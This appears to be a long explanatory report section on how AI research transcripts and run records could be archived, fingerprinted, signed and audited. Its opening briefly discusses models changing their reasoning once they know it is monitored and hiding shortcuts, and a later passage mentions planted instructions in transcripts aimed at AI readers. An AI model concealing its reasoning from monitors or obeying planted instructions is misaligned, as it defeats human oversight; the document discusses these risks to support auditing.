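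Models may eventually change their reasoning because they know people read it. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might become aware that people monitor its reasoning, and it could learn this from published transcripts or from articles about them. For now, models are not very good at acting on such knowledge. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this limitation as reassuring, but the limitation may not last.

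Old records can also help developers notice when something has gone wrong. OpenAI found its accidental grading by building a system to detect it and scanning the records it had kept of previous training runs. Saved transcripts could help in the same way. If models gradually stopped admitting to shortcuts, researchers would need the older, blunter transcripts to see the change.

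## How could an archive of AI reasoning work?

Most proposals for archiving AI reasoning transcripts fit one of five arrangements, which differ in who holds the record, who can read it, and when.

With **no duty**, the developer decides what to keep and what to show, which is roughly the position today. No journal or mathematicians' body could stop OpenAI from deleting the transcripts behind its October results. Under a duty to **keep and show on request**, the developer treats run records as laboratories treat notebooks. In a **sealed deposit**, the developer gives the record, or just its digital fingerprint, to an outside party before announcing the result. The deposit stays sealed until a condition agreed in advance is met, such as a priority dispute arising or ten years passing. With **tiered access**, everyone can see part of the record and vetted readers can see more. **Full publication**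 lets anyone read everything.

| Arrangement | Checking | Credit | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Only what the developer chooses to release | Disputes may rest on memories and private messages | Archive exposes nothing, but investigators may find nothing either |
| Keep and show on request | Good, if the holder is honest | Dates and prompts survive, but the holder could edit them | Record stays private, though thieves may target it |
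| Sealed deposit | None until someone opens it | Strong on dates | Very little exposure, especially if only the fingerprint leaves the company |
| Tiered access | Good, but only a few people can do it | Good, if a neutral reader sees both sides' records | Depends on the vetting and on the readers' own security |
| Full publication | Widest | Widest, but can expose other people's unpublished ideas | Weakest, for the reasons in the previous section |

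The best kind of archive depends on the result. A sealed deposit is little use to a doctor who has to decide today whether to believe an agent's analysis of patient records. She needs a public action log, or at least a count of the tests the agent ran. Readers can check a Lean proof without an archive, so it hardly matters that a sealed deposit does little to help them check it, and the deposit could be valuable as evidence of dates.

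An archive can also treat the parts of a run record differently. Ana Ruiz could publish her prompt log and action log, which are short and mostly harmless, and seal the reasoning transcript if she had it.

The Navier–Stokes dispute is a good test case. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations in late August but wanted time to make it readable. They could have deposited a fingerprint of the proof then, which would have established its date without revealing its contents. OpenAI could have done the same with its prompt log in September. Neither deposit would have settled the question about training data.

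### How a fingerprint works

A fingerprint comes from a program called a hash function. The usual choice, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, but changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the code from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two different files that share a code.

Suppose Ruiz used an open-weight model, so she has the raw transcript. She could proceed like this:

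1. On March 3, when the run ends, she puts the whole run record in one file and computes its fingerprint.
2. She publishes the 64 characters somewhere that she can't backdate, such as a repository that stamps each deposit with the date. The file itself stays on her laptop.
3. A year later, a rival says that the idea of joining two networks was his. Ruiz gives the file to the journal.
4. The editor computes the fingerprint of that file and compares it with the published one. If they match, Ruiz already had this exact file on March 3.

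Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram with the letters in alphabetical order. He revealed the sentence two years later. Ruiz's version is much harder to cheat, because the letters of an anagram can form more than one sentence.

If her software changes the line endings when she copies the file, the codes won't match, even though the words are the same. A rival could also guess a short record. If she fingerprinted only the sentence "The conjecture is false", the rival could try a few likely sentences until one gave the right code. Adding a long string of random characters to the file prevents this.

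The match proves that nobody has changed the file since March 3, but not that the file was complete or genuine on that day. Ruiz could have deleted an embarrassing message before computing the fingerprint, or written the whole transcript herself. She could also have run the agent 50 times and fingerprinted only the run that worked.

Fingerprints even make one kind of cheating easier. Ruiz could publish 50 of them, for 50 different accounts of how she made the discovery, and later reveal only the one that suited her. An archive should therefore require depositors to account for every fingerprint they submit. A hash chain, such as CreditMap's chain of fingerprints, helps because removing a record from the middle leaves a visible break. But it doesn't help detect a run that Ruiz never entered in the chain.

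An archive meant to last for decades should also be ready to replace its hash function. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and SHA-256 may not stay secure forever. The archive would need to compute new fingerprints while people still trusted the old ones.

### Who should sign the record?

A digital signature can show who vouches for a file. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. If Ruiz signs her own transcript, readers learn only that she vouches for it. A signature from the company that ran the model would be much stronger evidence that she didn't write the text herself.

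The company could sign without revealing any reasoning. With each answer, it could send Ruiz a signed statement containing the fingerprint of the raw transcript, the model version, the time, and the number of runs her account had made on the problem. If she later published run 50, readers would know to ask about the other 49. She could still hide runs by using a second account or another company's model.

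This works less well when the company also made the discovery. OpenAI's signature on its own October transcripts would prove only that OpenAI vouched for them. It would need to deposit the fingerprints with a third party as soon as each run ended, before anyone knew which results would attract attention. The third party would only have to confirm the date, not read the transcripts or understand the mathematics.

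A signature also can't prove that the company used the model it named. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to prove this. The company first commits to a particular model, much as Ruiz commits to a file, and then produces a cryptographic proof that this model generated each response. A user could then detect if a service had substituted a cheaper model or if an attacker had tampered with the text.

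Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, is open source but slow. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If the cost rises in proportion, proving a $500 run would cost $35,000 to $47,500. That might be worth paying for a famous result, but not for hundreds of ordinary ones. Even a perfect proof of this kind would not show whether the transcript was faithful.

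### Packing the record so that others can use it

An archived file is of little use if nobody can interpret it in 20 years, even if its fingerprint still matches. Two existing standards help keep files interpretable. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a vocabulary for describing where something came from. Its three main terms are entity (a thing, such as a file), activity (something that happened) and agent (whoever or whatever was responsible). In Ruiz's case, the file containing the 34-point network is an entity, the last of the 212 searches is the activity that generated it, and Ruiz and the model are both agents.

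RO-Crate is a standard for packaging research files with a machine-readable description of what each file is and how the files are related. Ruiz could use it to bundle her network, search program and logs, with PROV-style links between them.

Neither standard was designed for AI's role in research. Xexéo points out that PROV is deliberately general, so it has no categories to distinguish, say, correcting grammar from supplying a central idea. An archive would have to add its own labels for these differences.

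*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) presents a research workbench that saves a whole session as one compressed ".science" file. The file holds the conversation, the versions of each output, the reviews, an RO-Crate description and checksums. A researcher can leave out some contents, but the package lists what she withheld, so a reader can tell a private file from a missing one. The software blocks an omission that would contradict the rest of the package, for example if the same data also appears in evidence that has to stay.

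The developers tested this with an analysis of five points on a straight line. They planted a wrong average in the first version, had a reviewer catch it, and then made a further revision that nobody reviewed. The plan also mentioned a statistical test that never ran. After they exported the session and imported it into another project, the failed review was still attached to the first version, the last version still had no review, and the planned test was not marked as completed.

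These distinctions are useful because a reader could easily assume that a review of one draft covers the next. But the developers also tried an ordinary, well-documented folder, and it too contained the evidence to answer all seven of their inspection questions. The special format may save labour and prevent copying mistakes, but a careful researcher can do much of the same work with folders and a good index.

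### Six rungs, and a log that watches

Barnes is more concerned with how much evidence a project provides than with its file format. His scale, the PROOF ladder, has six levels, and each adds to the one below.

| Level | What the researcher adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Tested code and data under version control | Outsiders can't see any of it |
| 2. Published | Public data and a full statement of how AI was used | Instructions for repeating the work |
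| 3. Reproducible | Those instructions, and fingerprints to compare files byte by byte | A public history of what the AI did |
| 4. Traceable | Raw data, every change, all prompts, and a log of human interventions | Evidence that another AI agent would get the same result |
| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis with a different agent, within limits stated in advance | Confirmation by independent researchers |
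| 6. Attested | Public, verifiable statements from others who regenerated it | Proof that the result is true |

In the last entry, Barnes himself warns that independent groups can share a misconception, use the same corrupt observations, or get the same bug from their agents. He expects only very prominent claims, such as the discovery of life on another world, to reach the top level soon. His software can currently certify a project only up to level 3.

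The ladder doesn't require reasoning transcripts at any level, which fits the evidence that checking a result depends mostly on records of actions. It adds fingerprints at level 3 and prompts at level 4. The ladder suits data analysis better than proof, because a proof can be confirmed without prompts.

K-Dense BYOK collects evidence as the work happens, in what its developers describe as a hash-chained lab notebook. In long projects, text often refers to results that have since changed, and the software's fingerprints can catch this. For example, if an agent writes that a graph supports its hypothesis, then fixes a bug and redraws the graph, the software marks the reference as stale. If the agent revises a conclusion, it has to add a new notebook entry, and the old one stays visible with a line through it.

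Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that the log doesn't record software library versions or random seeds, which other people may need to repeat the work. They cite a study by Samuel and Mietchen that tried to rerun 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software could be installed. Only 879, or about 8%, reproduced the original result. The log also omits work sent to remote computers, and it can miss a changed file if the size and modification time stay the same.

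The developers compared their assistant with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks. An AI judge scored the assistant 64.5% on how well others could regenerate and trace its work, compared with 26.0% for Claude Science, which ran the same model, and 38.3% for Biomni Lab. This suggests that the quality of records depends on the software around a model as well as on the model itself. However, the developers ran the comparison themselves, the judge could tell which platform had produced each set of files, and the scores covered the delivered files, not the log.

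The log is also a plain text file on the researcher's computer, so she could rewrite it. A hash chain wouldn't stop her, because she could recompute every fingerprint. Sending the latest fingerprint to an outside repository each evening would solve most of this problem with little effort.

### Should an archive keep claims instead of prompts?

Some researchers think an archive should not be organised around logs of prompts and actions. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that a reviewer usually wants to know what evidence supports a sentence in the paper, and who or what accepted it, rather than which call to the model came next.

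They would therefore give each important product of a run its own permanent identifier, including drafts, tables, code versions, rejected candidates, and individual claims. In one of their examples, an agent writes that its method scored 87.4. The archive stores that claim as a separate record, linked to the exact place in the results file where the number should be. A checking program finds 84.7 there and marks the claim as failed. A reviewer can list all the failed or unsupported claims in the final paper without reading the hundreds of steps that led to them.

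In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the main effort for a reader checking an AI-written report is tracing each claim to its evidence. They also argue that PROV and similar records show what a system ran but not why a claim is right. They want developers to measure how much effort an audit takes.

Yin and colleagues give a convincing account of what a reviewer needs, but they haven't tested whether their proposed design saves reviewers time. The design also depends on someone deciding during the run what counts as a claim. A historian might care most about a passing remark that was never given an identifier, like the line in OpenAI's edited reasoning about number fields deserving a closer look. Yin and colleagues would also keep the ordinary logs, and an archive could attach the raw transcript to the same package for readers with unusual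 questions.

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), applies a similar idea to an agent's beliefs. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below. The registry never deletes an entry. In one run, the agent proposed a hypothesis at 35% and abandoned it when the evidence lowered the probability to 16%.

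They tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief, while the agent with the registry made such updates regularly. Each agent had only three runs. For Ruiz, such a registry would show when the agent began to doubt the conjecture and what evidence it gave, which an action log leaves out.

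The numbers are the model's statements, so they can be as unfaithful as a transcript. Every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or may not have tested them hard enough. The registry also changes how the agent works, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done without it.

### Cheap to store, expensive to read

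At 20 million tokens, the top of Leech and colleagues' rough range for a typical October result, and about 4 bytes a token, one transcript takes up

20,000,000 × 4 bytes = 80 megabytes

and 372 of them take up about 30 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. If OpenAI's model wrote as much on each of the 4,000 or so problems it tried, the whole collection would come to about 320 gigabytes, less than many laptops can hold. The Navier–Stokes run was far larger, but storage is no reason to delete transcripts of ordinary results.

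Reading one transcript of that length, however, would take the 1,000 hours estimated in the previous section, or half a working year. Reading all 372 would take 372,000 hours, or 186 years of full-time work. Even a transcript of 1 million tokens, at the bottom of the range, would take 50 hours. Most readers would therefore need software to make use of transcripts published in full.

An AI system could do the first reading. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, it could read one 20-million-token transcript for $40 and all 372 for about $15,000. Suppose it splits a transcript into 2,000 passages of 10,000 tokens and looks for signs that the model took an idea from an uncited paper. If it wrongly flags 1% of the passages, a referee would have 20 false alarms to read. At half an hour each, that would take ten hours, which is a lot of work but possible.

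The machine reader will also miss things. It may not connect a remark in passage 12 with a decision in passage 1,900, because each looks harmless on its own. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested missed about a fifth of the flawed projects, even when it had the logs and code. The transcript may also contain text from web pages the agent read, including instructions planted to mislead any AI that reads them.

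People should therefore trust a machine reader more when it finds something than when it doesn't. If it quotes a suspicious passage and gives its position, anyone with access can check the quotation in minutes, but checking a report that a transcript contains no human hint or dangerous method could take the full 1,000 hours. Running several models from different companies would make it less likely that they all miss the same thing, but a company that fears copying may not want a rival's model to read its transcripts.

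### Restricted records elsewhere

Biologists have already had to publish results while withholding details that could help someone cause harm. In 2013, researchers in California reported what seemed to be the first new botulinum toxin in 40 years, found in a case of infant botulism. They kept its genetic sequence secret so that nobody could make the toxin before there was an effective antitoxin, according to the infectious disease news service CIDRAP (*Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*). The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual rule that authors must deposit sequences. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a life science paper had left out details for security reasons (*Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, 2013).

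The danger was smaller than the researchers had thought, because an existing antitoxin worked, as a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin reported in 2015. The team could test it because vetted laboratories had received the bacterial strain, even though the sequence was secret. But according to CIDRAP, the geneticist Paul Keim complained that other scientists had to work out the sequence again, when the discoverers could have shared it confidentially. He suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date for its release.

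Both suggestions would suit AI transcripts. A third party could read a withheld transcript and judge whether the danger is real. A fixed date for review would make the developer justify keeping the transcript secret. Releasing transcripts automatically on that date would be riskier, because some attack methods may still be dangerous.

A more recent case used tiered access. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) studied whether AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could slip past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The paper appeared in *Science*, but an outside biosecurity organisation manages access to the sensitive data and considers who is asking and why. Readers can learn that the weakness exists, and qualified researchers can apply for the details they need to fix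 it.

A transcript is harder to divide into tiers than a set of protein sequences. Each sequence is a separate file that its authors can grade by risk, but a dangerous idea in a transcript may be spread over many pages of harmless mathematics.

METR's work with Anthropic is the nearest precedent for opening an AI company's private records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it.

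Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Despite its access, METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved four companies. There, METR could tell readers that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

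A mathematician could read the Navier–Stokes prompts on similar terms. She might report that no person had suggested the crucial construction, and that her finding didn't depend on anything she had to leave out. The public would have to trust her, and she might hesitate to criticise a company that could refuse her access next time. A mathematical society could reduce that pressure by choosing the reader itself.

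She would also need to know that the company had given her the whole record. Yin and colleagues propose that a redaction should hide the contents of an event but not the fact that it happened. The company could do this by computing a fingerprint for every message, with random characters added so that nobody could guess short messages, and depositing the full list of fingerprints before she arrived. If it then blacked out message 4,017, she would still see that the message existed, and the company couldn't later replace it with a more innocent one.
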